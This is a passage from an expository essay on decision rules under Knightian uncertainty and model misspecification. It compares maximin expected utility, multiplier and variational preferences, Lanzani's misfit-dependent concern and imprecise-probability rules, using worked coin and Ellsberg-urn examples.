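because the worst state in the set "black or yellow" is yellow, and the ticket does not pay on yellow. The ticket on "black or yellow" pays in both of those states, so it is worth 2/3. The next table also shows what happens if the agent counts the best utility in each set, or divides the weight equally between the states.

| Ticket | Worst utility in each set | Equal division | Best utility in each set |
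|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that counts only the worst utility makes Ellsberg's choices, red and then "black or yellow". One that counts only the best utility makes the opposite choices, black and then "red or yellow". An agent that weights the worst and best utilities equally is indifferent in both choices, as is a Bayesian who considers black and yellow equally likely. All three agents have the same evidence and understand it equally well.

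We can describe the coin in the same way. The evidence gives a weight of 0.4 to heads, 0.4 to tails and 0.2 to "heads or tails". The heads bet gains 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, so it is worth

0.4·60 + 0.4·(−50) + 0.2·(−50) = −6 cents

If the agent counted the best utility in each set instead, the last term would be 0.2·60 and the bet would be worth +16 cents.

These values match the earlier ones because the method is a special case of maximin expected utility. V equals the lowest expected utility over all the probability distributions that can be formed by dividing each set's weight among its states. For the Ellsberg urn, the probability of black in these distributions ranges from 0 to 2/3. Hill notes the general result in terms of belief functions, which give each event the total weight of the sets that lie wholly inside it. In the urn, black and yellow each have a belief of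 0, while "black or yellow" has a belief of 2/3, so beliefs do not add up as probabilities do.

Mukerji's and Ghirardato's approach makes the credal set less arbitrary. An agent doesn't have to pick a threshold, because the weights determine the set. What the agent knows determines the weights, at least for an urn with a known number of red balls. Hill says economists have had difficulty finding an intuitive justification for deciding with belief functions, but an agent that is aware of the limits of its understanding does seem to have a reason to leave some weight undivided.

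Counting the worst utility because the evidence guarantees nothing better depends on preferring what is guaranteed to what is only possible. The evidence guarantees at least a 1/3 chance of winning with the red ticket. The chance with the black ticket could be zero, but it could also be 2/3. An agent doesn't acquire a preference for the guaranteed chance just by recognising that its evidence is incomplete.

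The method also has trouble with contingencies that the agent has not foreseen at all, because to calculate V the agent has to know the worst result each option could have within each set. Someone betting on an urn knows that the worst result is winning nothing, but someone who introduces a new technology and admits that it may have consequences nobody has thought of cannot say what the worst one is.

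### How much support is enough?

Outside urn problems, an agent has to decide how well supported a distribution must be to count. Hill shows that an agent that avoids this decision by keeping every distribution consistent with its evidence keeps far too many. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn a million times, replacing it each time, and half the draws are black. These draws rule out only that all the balls are black or that none are. A 0.001 chance of drawing black fits the draws extremely badly but is still logically consistent with them. A maximin agent that kept all these chances would act as if it had learned almost nothing about the urn.

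The agent could instead measure reliability by relative likelihood. This is the probability of the observed results under a given chance, divided by their probability under the chance that fits them best. The agent discards chances whose relative likelihood is below a cut-off. Suppose all it knows about a coin is that half of the tosses so far have landed heads.

| Cut-off | Chances of heads kept after 10 tosses | Tosses needed before the agent buys either coin bet alone |
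|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 168 |
| 1/10 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 556 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 1,666 |

After a million tosses, all three cut-offs leave only chances within 0.002 of a half. The choice of cut-off matters little when evidence is plentiful, which is a good reply to the complaint that evidence has no effect on a credal set. But it matters most when evidence is scarce, which is when people want a special rule for severe uncertainty. After ten tosses, the agent can't work out from anything about the coin whether to wait for 168 tosses or 1,666. A Bayesian who began by treating every chance as equally likely would buy a bet after the first ten.

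Asking people for their probability intervals doesn't solve the problem. Hill notes that someone who reports an interval has to balance accuracy against informativeness, since a wider interval is more likely to contain the right figure but tells the listener less. People make this trade-off differently, so two experts with the same evidence may report intervals of different widths. A maximin agent that uses their reports will then act on the experts' preferences between accuracy and informativeness as well as their knowledge.

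A Bayesian's prior is often arbitrary too, as defenders of credal sets can point out, but an arbitrary prior may make an option look either better or worse than it should. Lowering the threshold adds distributions to the set without removing any, so it cannot raise an option's lowest expected utility. An agent that doubts its judgement and lowers the threshold to be safe has therefore decided to be more pessimistic, whether or not it sees the decision that way.

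### Which uncertainty is Knightian?

Even an agent that knew the right threshold would have to decide which of its uncertainties the set should cover. In the coin example, the set covers the coin's bias but not how it will land. Soares objects that this boundary is arbitrary. He says a person using the rule has to treat part of their uncertainty as a feature of the world, when all of it is a lack of knowledge.

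One possible answer to this objection comes from bundled bets. Over many bets on the same coin, luck in the individual flips mostly cancels out but a mistake about the coin's bias does not, so an agent can have a practical reason to worry more about the bias. That reason doesn't apply to a single bet, or to bets on different coins whose biases are unrelated.

Soares changes the lopsided tennis match to show how much depends on where an agent draws the boundary. The match is now over, and a trusted friend gives the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel, one of the players, won. The agent has not worked out whether the sentence is true. A perfect reasoner would give Anabel's victory a probability of either 0 or 1, so the agent may take {0, 1} as its credal set. It then refuses to bet on either player even at odds of a billion to one, although it was willing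 to bet at 100 to one when its set was {0.01, 0.99}.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin could reply that reliability depends on the information the agent has managed to use. The agent has learned nothing about who won, so it should keep the probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. That seems right, but it makes the original refusal harder to defend. The agent's usable information is evenly balanced between the players, so 0.5 seems a better measure of how far it supports Anabel than 0.01 or 0.99. Those figures describe how often she would win if the agent knew which player was better. The agent can use them only if it has already decided to treat its uncertainty about the better player differently from its uncertainty about the result.

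Hill's model makes the boundary between ordinary and Knightian uncertainty less sharp, because an agent can have many degrees of confidence and doesn't need to label each uncertainty as one or the other. But the agent still has to evaluate each option with one particular set of probability distributions, and using that set imposes the same kind of boundary.

One can think Knightian uncertainty is real without accepting a worst-case rule for it. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* accepts that regulators may know an activity could have any of several bad outcomes without being able to assign probabilities to them. But it finds serious problems with responding by eliminating the worst case.

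### Unknown unknowns without a worst case

Soares accepts that people's probabilities are imprecise, that the future often surprises them, and that they are often wise to delay a decision or look for more information. Observations like these lead people to speak of Knightian uncertainty, but he denies that any of them requires a new decision rule. A reasoner with limited time and ability can widen its error bars, expect its beliefs to change in directions it can't predict, and still maximise expected utility.

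The hardest case for this view is an unknown unknown, a possibility the reasoner has failed to imagine. A Bayesian can assign some probability, say 20 per cent, to "something I haven't thought of", then look at how past surprises affected similar plans. If most of them made the plans go worse, the Bayesian should lower their estimate of how well this plan will go. If surprises have helped as often as they have harmed, the Bayesian has no reason to change the estimate but more reason to keep their options open.

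The heads bet shows how such a Bayesian can look cautious. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. It will learn which tomorrow, and the bet will still be on offer. Buying today is worth 5 cents. By waiting, the agent can buy the bet only if the chance turns out to be 0.6, which is worth

½·16 + ½·0 = 8 cents

The Bayesian agent therefore declines today. If the offer ended tonight, it would buy, while the maximin agent would still refuse. The Bayesian agent is cautious because waiting could bring useful information, so its caution disappears when waiting would not help.

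A reserve for unimagined possibilities is hard to update, however. Bayes' rule requires the agent to know how probable its evidence would be under each hypothesis, and the agent can't calculate this for a hypothesis it can't describe. Past surprises are a useful guide only if future ones resemble them. In an unfamiliar situation, the 20 per cent and its expected effects are little more than guesses. Defenders of credal sets can fairly say that these guesses are no better founded than a reliability threshold, but having to guess doesn't give the agent a reason to assume the worst.

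Someone whose plans usually turn out worse than predicted should expect the next one to do so as well, and choosing by a worst case may be a simple way to correct for this. Soares allows that maximin expected utility may be a useful heuristic for people, who tend to be overconfident and often forget that extra money or time is worth less the more of it they have. The correction is rough, though, because its size depends on the width of the credal set rather than the size of the person's usual error. It has no effect on an overconfident person whose set contains only one distribution. Soares thinks that someone who could remove their biases and assign correct utilities to their options would have no use for the rule.

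### When every option looks terrible

A maximin agent that acknowledges its ignorance may have an enormous credal set. Soares points out that a reasoner can never completely rule out being badly wrong about the world, and that it cannot guard against the true worst case in any complicated situation. If the agent's credal set includes such possibilities, every option may have a disastrous lowest expected utility.

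The choice can then depend on the numbers about which the agent knows least. Suppose plan A normally yields a utility of 150 and plan B yields 100. Either plan might cause a catastrophe that costs 1,000,000. The agent can't rule out a probability of catastrophe as high as 0.0011 for A or 0.0010 for B. The lowest expected utilities are

A: 150 − 1,100 = −950

B: 100 − 1,000 = −900

The agent chooses B because the difference of one in ten thousand between two poorly known upper limits outweighs the difference of 50 in what the plans normally yield. A Bayesian's choice can also depend on a small probability of catastrophe, but the Bayesian uses its best estimates, which may be far below the upper limits and may favour the other plan.

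A decision requires only a ranking of the options, so the agent can choose even if every option looks bad. If a catastrophe is equally likely whatever the agent does, and its probability is unrelated to the other uncertainties in the set, it lowers the value of every option by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. This reply deals with many far-fetched possibilities, such as an asteroid strike tomorrow. It doesn't help in the example of the two plans, because each plan has its own risk.

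Hill can reply that the agent should use a small set of distributions for ordinary decisions. Someone choosing a restaurant need not consider every way the meal might lead to disaster. This makes the rule usable in daily life. But higher stakes call for a larger set, so when catastrophe is a serious concern, the agent's choice is more likely to depend on poorly known upper limits.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin's threshold allows a further reply. An agent that cannot rule out a hypothesis may still have so little evidence for it that it falls below the threshold, which is how most people would treat the suggestion that a meal will end the world. The agent then has to judge that the evidence is too weak to matter, even though the catastrophe would be enormous. A Bayesian makes a similar judgement by giving the hypothesis a very small probability, and can also weigh that probability against the size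 of the catastrophe. An agent that only compares reliability with a threshold ignores a hypothesis just below it and gives full effect to one just above it.

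## Does the fear that all one's models are wrong lead to robust choice?

An agent that is unsure which of its models is right may also fear misspecification, meaning that none of them is right. A central bank, for example, may compare several models of inflation and know that each leaves out something important. Bayes' rule can handle doubt about which model on a list is right, because it moves probability from models that predict badly to models that predict better, but it can't move probability to a model that isn't on the list.

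In an example from *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), an agent repeatedly bets on a coin, gaining 1 for a correct guess, losing 1 for a wrong one and getting 0 if it stays out. It considers only two models, a 0.9 chance of heads and a 0.4 chance, and initially thinks them equally likely. The true chance is 0.6. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of the 0.4 model are about ten billion to one, so the agent bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss. A coin with a 0.4 chance of heads would produce at least 60 heads in fewer than one in 10,000 series of 100 tosses, but Bayes' rule only compares the models with each other, and the 0.9 model fits even worse.

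### The multiplier rule

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule in 2001 for an agent that has a best guess, the distribution P, but does not fully trust it. Hansen and Sargent complain that Savage's system had removed the agent's possible misspecification from the concerns of economists. Under their multiplier rule, the agent values an option by

V(a) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(a)] + θ·KL(Q‖P) }

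Here Q ranges over all probability distributions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s)·log(Q(s)/P(s))

The divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives some probability to a state that P rules out. It also measures how fast evidence against P would accumulate if Q were true. If P gives heads a probability of 0.5 and Q gives it 0.4, the divergence is about 0.020 per toss, so 100 tosses of a coin that follows Q will typically favour Q over P by a factor of only 7 or 8.

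The number θ is positive, has the same units as utility and measures how much the agent trusts P. If θ is high, the penalty for moving away from P keeps the minimising Q close to P. One can picture a hostile opponent who picks Q and incurs the penalty. Hansen and his co-authors, in a passage that Lanzani quotes, treat this opponent as a tool for analysing how fragile a decision is. Unlike Paranoid Perry, the agent doesn't have to believe that the opponent exists.

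The minimum has a simple solution. Let Z = E_P[exp(−u/θ)], and define a distorted distribution by

Q\*(s) = P(s)·exp(−u(s)/θ) / Z

Compared with P, it gives more probability to states in which the option does badly. Taking logs gives u(s) = −θ·log(Q\*(s)/P(s)) − θ·log Z. Putting this into the multiplier formula gives, for any Q that P does not rule out,

E_Q[u] + θ·KL(Q‖P) = θ·KL(Q‖Q\*) − θ·log Z

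Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals Q\*. The agent therefore finds the minimum at Q\*, and the option's value is

V(a) = −θ·log E_P[exp(−u(a)/θ)]

For the heads bet, suppose the agent's best guess is a 0.5 chance of heads. The bet gains 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, so its value in dollars is

−θ·log(½·exp(−0.60/θ) + ½·exp(0.50/θ))

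| θ, in dollars | Distorted probability of heads | Heads bet is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.50 | +5.0 cents |
| 10 | 0.47 | +3.5 cents |
| 3.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −9.4 cents |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | −43.1 cents |

The agent refuses the bet if θ is below about 3.0. At that threshold, the bet loses an average of 5 cents under the distorted distribution, and the penalty adds 5 cents back. The tails bet has the same value, with the distortion in the other direction. The two bets together are worth 10 cents at every θ, because they pay the same in both states and the opponent gains nothing by moving away from P. The multiplier rule therefore reproduces the pessimist's pattern of refusing each bet alone but accepting the two together.

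When θ is large, an option's value is approximately

E_P[u] − Var_P(u)/(2θ)

which approaches ordinary expected utility as θ grows. As θ approaches zero, the value approaches the option's worst outcome among the states that P allows. For the heads bet this is a loss of 50 cents, much worse than the 6 cents that the pessimist with chances from 0.4 to 0.6 expects to lose. So an agent with very little trust in P follows plain maximin, not maximin expected utility.

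Hansen and Sargent also considered a version that limits the divergence instead of penalizing it. If the agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility over all Q with KL(Q‖P) of at most 0.020, the probability of heads ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent follows maximin expected utility with exactly that credal set. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, notes that economists use the multiplier version in applications because it is easier to work with.

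### The axioms behind the penalty

Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced a broader class of rules in 2006, called variational preferences. These replace θ·KL(Q‖P) with a general penalty c(Q):

V(a) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(a)] + c(Q) }

The penalty must be convex, equal zero for at least one distribution, and meet a mild continuity condition. If it is zero inside a credal set and infinite outside it, the agent follows maximin expected utility. If it is zero at P and infinite elsewhere, the agent maximises expected utility.

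As Strzalecki reports, Maccheroni and his co-authors showed that an agent's preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy six axioms. In their setting, an option yields a lottery with known odds in each state, so two options can be mixed by drawing lots between them.

- The agent can rank any two options, and its rankings are transitive.
- If one option's lottery is at least as good as another's in every state, the agent likes the first option at least as much.
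- The agent's preferences do not jump when the proportions of a mixture change slightly.
- The agent is not indifferent between all options.
- If the agent mixes two options with the same sure lottery, replacing that lottery with another one does not reverse its preference between the mixtures.
- If the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

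Strzalecki proves that adding the Sure-Thing Principle to this list narrows the class to multiplier preferences. His theorem requires at least three separate events that the agent does not treat as impossible, and a technical condition if there are infinitely many states. It is surprising that the axioms allow only the relative entropy penalty and the one for ordinary expected utility, because relative entropy does not appear in the Sure-Thing Principle.

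The last axiom in the list, uncertainty aversion, is the one that makes the agent pessimistic. To see this, consider an optimist who imagines a friendly opponent and values an option by

max over Q of { E_Q[u(a)] − θ·KL(Q‖P) } = θ·log E_P[exp(u(a)/θ)]

This optimist satisfies the Sure-Thing Principle and all the other axioms, but dislikes mixtures instead of liking them. The optimist and the pessimist have the same best guess and trust it equally little, but with θ at $3, the optimist values the heads bet at 10 cents and the pessimist values it at nothing.

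Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, describe uncertainty aversion as a preference for diversification, and think it reasonable to expect people to have it. Hedging narrows the range of possible results, but it limits gains as well as losses. Hill notes that a hedge between bets on two events halves both the uncertainty and the winnings, so only someone who already dislikes uncertainty is sure to want it.

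### When the agent looks like a more risk-averse Bayesian

The formula −θ·log E_P[exp(−u/θ)] ranks options in the same order as E_P[−exp(−u/θ)], the expected utility of an ordinary Bayesian with prior P and utility function −exp(−u/θ), which is more risk-averse than u. Strzalecki points out that nobody can distinguish this Bayesian from an agent who uses the formula by watching them choose among bets whose results depend only on the uncertain state. An agent that refuses the heads bet may distrust its best guess or may just dislike risk.

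Distinguishing them requires a second source of uncertainty, with odds that the agent trusts. The multiplier agent uses u to evaluate gambles with known odds and is more cautious only about P. The next table shows the value of some options in cents when θ is $2. For the doubtful coin, a 0.5 chance of heads is only a best guess.

| Option | Multiplier agent | More risk-averse Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
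| Heads bet on the doubtful coin | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Heads bet on a coin known to be fair | +5 | −2.5 |
| Known fair toss between heads and tails bets on the doubtful coin | +5 | −2.5 |
| Both bets on the doubtful coin | +10 | +10 |

The multiplier agent accepts the fair toss because it gives an average gain of 5 cents whichever way the doubtful coin lands. The Bayesian still sees an even chance of losing 50 cents.

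For the same reason, the multiplier agent can explain one of Ellsberg's experiments but not the other. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. If the agent's best guess at the probability of red in the unknown urn is 0.5, the prize has a utility of 1 and θ is 1, a ticket on red is worth 0.50 from the known urn and 0.38 from the unknown one. Strzalecki shows that a multiplier agent prefers the known urn at any finite θ. But Ellsberg's choices from the three-colour urn violate the Sure-Thing Principle, so the agent can't make them if it treats the three colours as its states.

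The answer also depends on which probabilities the agent distrusts. If it treats the coin's two possible chances of heads, 0.4 and 0.6, as the states and trusts the odds given each chance, the multiplier rule becomes the smooth model with an exponential φ. The agent then refuses the heads bet only if θ is below about $0.10, instead of $3.0. A value of θ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distribution the agent doubts.

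Strzalecki suggests measuring θ by comparing what people will pay for bets on the two urns. Suppose someone with utility linear in money would pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on the known urn and 45 cents for one on the unknown urn. Their θ is about $2.50, low enough for them to refuse the heads bet. The measurement shows how strongly a person reacts to doubt about the urn, but not whether that reaction is reasonable.

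### Several models, none of them trusted

An agent with several models may be unsure which is best and also fear that all of them are wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) separate these two worries in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. Their "structured" models are the ones the agent has substantive reasons to consider, such as a set of climate models. All other distributions are "unstructured", and the agent uses them only to test how badly a decision could go if the structured models are wrong. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020) makes the same distinction and uses relative entropy to limit how far the unstructured models may be from the structured ones.

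If C is the set of structured models, the version of their rule that uses relative entropy is

V(a) = min over P in C of [ min over Q of { E_Q[u(a)] + θ·KL(Q‖P) } ]

The inner minimum accounts for the fear that P is wrong, and the outer minimum accounts for doubt about which P to use. The rule reduces to maximin expected utility when θ is unlimited, and to the multiplier rule when there is only one structured model. The table shows the value of the heads bet, in cents, for three sets of structured models.

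| θ, in dollars | Only 0.5 | From 0.46 to 0.54 | From 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +5.0 | +0.6 | −6.0 |
| 10 | +3.5 | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| 3 | 0 | −4.3 | −10.7 |
| 1 | −9.4 | −13.3 | −19.0 |

A maximin agent that considers chances from 0.46 to 0.54 buys the bet, but even a mild fear of misspecification reverses the decision. The agent then buys only if θ is above about $25.

To derive their rule, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the agent two preference relations. The first, firm preference, holds only if every structured model supports it after allowing for misspecification, so it leaves many options unranked. The second governs actual choices and must rank all options. An axiom called consistency requires the agent to follow its firm preferences when it has them. Another axiom, caution, makes the agent choose a sure result over an uncertain option unless it firmly prefers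 the uncertain one.

Suppose the structured models range from 0.4 to 0.6 and θ is $10. Depending on the model, the heads bet is worth between −7.4 and +14.5 cents, so the agent has no firm preference between buying and declining. The caution axiom makes it decline. An equally simple axiom, also compatible with consistency, could make it buy whenever it does not firmly prefer the sure result.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider an agent without caution, which may combine the values from its models in any way that respects firm preferences, including a Bayesian average. They point out that the prior then needs a new meaning, because an agent that thinks all its models are wrong can't give each a probability of being true. It can instead give each a probability of being the best approximation to the truth. If the agent gives equal probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps θ at $10, it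 values the heads bet at about 3.5 cents and buys it.

Dropping caution removes the pessimism about which model to use, but the agent still assumes unfavourable departures from each model. This second pessimism comes from an axiom that makes the agent's firm preferences favour mixtures, much like uncertainty aversion in Strzalecki's list. If the firm preferences instead satisfy the ordinary independence axiom, under which mixing two options with a third never changes which is better, fear of misspecification does not affect the agent's decisions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow for such an agent, and describe being averse to doubt about the models without fearing misspecification as a matter of taste.

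### Concern that depends on past fit

A fixed θ takes no account of evidence about the models. In Lanzani's version, the agent updates its probabilities for the models by Bayes' rule, and its fear of misspecification rises or falls with how well they have fitted the data. It values an option by averaging the multiplier values over the models:

V(a) = Σ μ(P)·min over Q of { E_Q[u(a)] + θ·KL(Q‖P) }

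Here μ(P) is the agent's current probability for model P. After t observations, the agent sets

1/θ = LLR / (c·t)

LLR is the log of a likelihood ratio. The ratio's numerator is the probability of the data under the best-fitting distribution in a much wider class, and its denominator is their probability under the best model on the list. Dividing LLR by t gives the average misfit per observation, and the positive constant c determines how strongly the agent reacts to it.

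For Lanzani's coin, the average misfit of the 0.4 model settles at about 0.081. The agent stops betting on tails if c is below 0.2, because 1/θ is then above log 1.5, or about 0.405. It then earns 0 by staying out, instead of losing 0.2 per toss. If its list had included the true chance of 0.6, the average misfit would have approached zero, and the agent would eventually have bet on heads and gained 0.2 per toss.

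Lanzani proves a general result of this kind. He calls a rule safe if its long-run average reward is at most slightly below what the agent could guarantee whatever happened. He calls it consistent if the agent does almost as well as possible when one of its models is nearly right. Suppose one model fits best whatever the agent does, and models whose predictions are close to its predictions for one action are also close for the others. Then, for any margin of error, some value of c makes the rule both safe and consistent. Expected utility with Bayesian updating isn't always safe, as the coin shows, and always choosing the maximin option isn't always consistent.

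This is a good performance argument because the guarantee doesn't require the usual assumption that one of the models is true. However, the right value of c depends on the decision problem. In the coin example, an agent whose c is above 0.2 still bets on tails and loses.

The guarantee is also modest. The agent that stays out gives up the gain of 0.2 from betting on heads, although the same tosses that show its models fit badly also show that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time. An agent that added a 0.6 chance of heads to its list would do better. Repairing the list is easy for a coin. The guarantee is more useful to a central bank, which may find that its models fit badly without being able to write down a better one.

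Lanzani also shows that the outcome depends on how the agent reacts to poor fit. An agent that makes too much allowance for chance ends up maximising expected utility under the best-fitting wrong models, if its behaviour settles down. If the agent instead demands too close a fit, perhaps because it expects small samples to match the true odds, it ends up guarding against every distribution that is minimally consistent with its models. Agents with the same data can therefore end up using anything from ordinary expected utility to an extreme worst-case rule. An agent that uses the average misfit may also alternate between caution and boldness. While it acts cautiously, its models fit well and its concern falls. It then tries a bolder action, finds that its models fit the results badly, and becomes cautious again. Lanzani uses this pattern to explain cycles in monetary policy.

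In one application, people face a tax rate that rises with income but think it is constant. They expect to pay their average rate on extra earnings, when the true rate on those earnings is higher, so they work more than is best for them. Concern about misspecification makes them work less, to reduce their exposure to a tax schedule they don't understand. Here caution happens to move their effort closer to the right level, but Lanzani finds that the same concern can make other biases worse, including the neglect of correlations.

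### Can poor fit justify the aversion?

Evidence that a model fits badly can justify trusting it less and considering other distributions, and the average misfit suggests how far from the model those distributions should extend. But it doesn't follow that the agent should value an option by the least favourable of them. A coin with an average misfit of 0.020 per toss from the fair-coin model could have a 0.4 chance of heads, which makes the heads bet a bad buy, or a 0.6 chance, which makes it a good one.

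If the agent can tell which way its model is wrong, it should correct its estimate, as a Bayesian does for the optimizer's curse. The correction may make the bet look better or worse. If the agent can't tell, the misfit alone gives it no more reason to expect an unfavourable error than a favourable one. An optimist could use Lanzani's formula for θ and become bolder as its models fit the data worse.

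Choosing how robust a decision rule should be leads back to the same question. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, study the simpler case in which the agent is unsure only of a model's parameters. They propose testing rules with different degrees of robustness before any data arrive and choosing the one that performs best. In their example, someone draws 50 balls from an urn and guesses the share of black ones, losing more the further the guess is from the truth. One rule guesses the sample share, and the other moves that guess a tenth of the way towards a half. The maximin criterion favours the second rule because it does better when the true share is a half, where both rules do worst. A Bayesian who considers every share equally likely prefers the first because it does better when the share is close to 0 or 1. The test can therefore determine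 the best degree of robustness only after someone has decided how much the worst case should count.

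## Do imprecise probabilities require a worst-case rule?

Theories of misspecification start with a model that the agent doesn't fully trust, while the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley start with the evidence. They hold that evidence often supports only a set of distributions, called a credal set, so an agent that adopts a single distribution claims to know more than it does. Beliefs represented by a credal set are called imprecise probabilities. An agent that holds them needs a way to make choices using the whole set, and a worst-case rule may seem the obvious one.

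### Why evidence may support only a set

Hill traces one argument for credal sets to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Suppose someone knows that exactly half the balls in one urn are white, but knows nothing about the mix of black and white balls in another. Keynes thought in 1921 that the probability of drawing white is 1/2 in both cases, but that the evidence for this figure has more weight in the first. A single number can't show this difference in weight, but an interval can, by being narrow for the first urn and wide for the second.

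A Bayesian can answer that the difference appears in the person's other beliefs. The person has different opinions about what the two urns contain, and a few draws would change their probability of white only for the unknown urn. Hill accepts this, but objects that these differences have no effect on a Bayesian's choice between single bets on the two urns. The objection is convincing only to someone who already thinks the weight of evidence should affect such a choice.

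*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives a more practical argument. An agent knows only that a coin's probability of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent, and has six options. If the agent picks a probability below 2/5, the best option pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Between 2/5 and 2/3, the best option pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and above 2/3 it pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent picks its probability arbitrarily, its choice of option is therefore arbitrary too.

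### Lower expectations as buying prices

Walley interpreted credal sets in terms of behaviour, as Ramsey and de Finetti had done for single probabilities. An option's lower expectation is its lowest expected value over the set, and the agent is prepared to buy the option at any price below it. The upper expectation is the highest expected value, and the agent is prepared to sell at any price above it. If a ticket pays $1.10 when the familiar coin lands heads, and the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the lower and upper expectations are 44 and 66 cents.

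The agent's prices have to be consistent with each other. If an agent would pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on heads and 60 cents for one on tails, it can end up paying $1.20 for a pair that returns $1, a certain loss of 20 cents. Troffaes calls this a sure loss, and it occurs exactly when no probability distribution is compatible with all the agent's prices. A milder fault is being willing to pay 40 cents for each ticket but only 80 cents for the pair. The pair returns $1 whatever happens, so the agent should be willing to pay any price up to $1 for it.

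Buying and selling prices that avoid these faults determine which trades the agent is committed to, but not what it should do when a ticket's price falls between them. At 50 cents, the $1.10 ticket on heads costs more than the agent's buying price and less than its selling price, so the agent has no commitment to buy or sell it. A maximin agent definitely prefers not to buy it, but that preference doesn't follow from the agent's buying and selling prices.

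### Rival rules for the same set

Several rules use the same credal set and agree with ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one distribution.

- Maximax chooses the option with the highest upper expectation.
- The Hurwicz rule scores an option by λ times its lower expectation plus 1 − λ times its upper expectation, where λ is a number from 0 to 1.
- Minimax regret looks at how far an option falls short of the best option under each distribution, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.
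- E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set.
- Maximality, which Walley favoured, allows any option unless some other option is better under every distribution in the set.

Suppose the agent may take the heads bet, take the tails bet or decline, and can't toss another coin to decide.

| Rule | Allowed choices | Reason |
|---|---|---|
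| Maximin expected utility | Decline | Lowest value is 0, against −6 cents for either bet |
| Maximax | Either bet | Highest value is 16 cents, against 0 for declining |
| Hurwicz | Either bet if λ is below 8/11, decline if it is above | Each bet scores 16 − 22λ cents |
| Minimax regret | Decline | Largest shortfall is 16 cents, against 22 for either bet |
| E-admissibility | Either bet | Heads is best above 0.5 and tails below it, and declining is never best |
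| Maximality | Any of the three | No option is better than another at every chance from 0.4 to 0.6 |

So a Hurwicz agent declines only if it puts a weight of more than about 0.73 on the worst case. E-admissibility rules out declining because, at every bias, at least one of the bets has a higher expected value. Maximality permits it because neither bet is better than declining at every bias. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose a bet, however, its expected gain is 5 cents at every bias, so maximality rules out declining too.

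None of these rules follows from holding the set. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, makes this point for medical decisions, where two defensible reviews of the evidence may disagree. The set gives each treatment a range of expected benefits but doesn't uniquely rank the treatments, so the analyst has to state a decision rule separately. Iskandar recommends maximin for a regulator who wants a conclusion that holds under every distribution compatible with the evidence, but denies that maximin is "the unique prescription of imprecise probability".

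The rule also affects how much an agent values information. Suppose the agent could learn how the coin will land before betting. It would then always pick the winning bet and gain 60 cents. A maximin agent who would otherwise decline to bet values this information at 60 cents. A Bayesian whose probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 expects to gain between 5 and 16 cents without it, and so values it at between 44 and 55 cents. Iskandar shows that in general information can be worth more to a maximin agent than to any Bayesian with a prior from the set.

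### The Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms

An argument for maximin therefore needs a reason to prefer it to the other rules. The best-known attempt is Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem. Its setting and five of its six axioms are the same as in the theory of variational preferences. Those five are weak order (a complete and transitive ranking), monotonicity, continuity, non-degeneracy (the agent is not indifferent between all options) and uncertainty aversion (a liking for mixtures of equally good options).

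The sixth, certainty independence, is stronger than its counterpart in that theory. It requires that if the agent mixes each of two options with the same sure outcome in the same proportions, its preference between them stays the same.

An agent satisfies all six conditions exactly when it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed and convex credal set, with a utility function that isn't constant. Its preferences determine the credal set uniquely.

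Certainty independence is weaker than the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which also covers mixtures with uncertain options. In the coin example, a maximin agent violates the stronger axiom. The agent would rather decline the heads bet than take it. If we mix each option half and half with the tails bet, declining becomes half a tails bet, whose lowest value is −3 cents, while the heads bet becomes a mixture worth 5 cents at every bias. The agent now prefers the second option, because the tails bet hedges the heads bet. Mixing each option with a sure 10 cents would not reverse the preference, because a sure sum cannot hedge anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that ordinary independence ignores hedging, and add that people can picture a mixture with a sure outcome more easily than a mixture with another gamble.

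Certainty independence still makes the size of a bet irrelevant to whether an agent accepts it, since shrinking a bet amounts to mixing it with a sure outcome of zero. An agent who follows the multiplier rule with θ at $2 violates certainty independence, because the agent refuses the heads bet but accepts it at half the size.

### Where the minimum comes from

The proof starts from each option's sure equivalent, which is the guaranteed utility the agent likes exactly as much as the option. Let x be the list of utilities an option yields in the different states, and let I(x) be the option's sure equivalent. In the coin example, the heads bet is (60, −50), in cents, and the tails bet is (−50, 60). For a maximin agent, each has a sure equivalent of −6.

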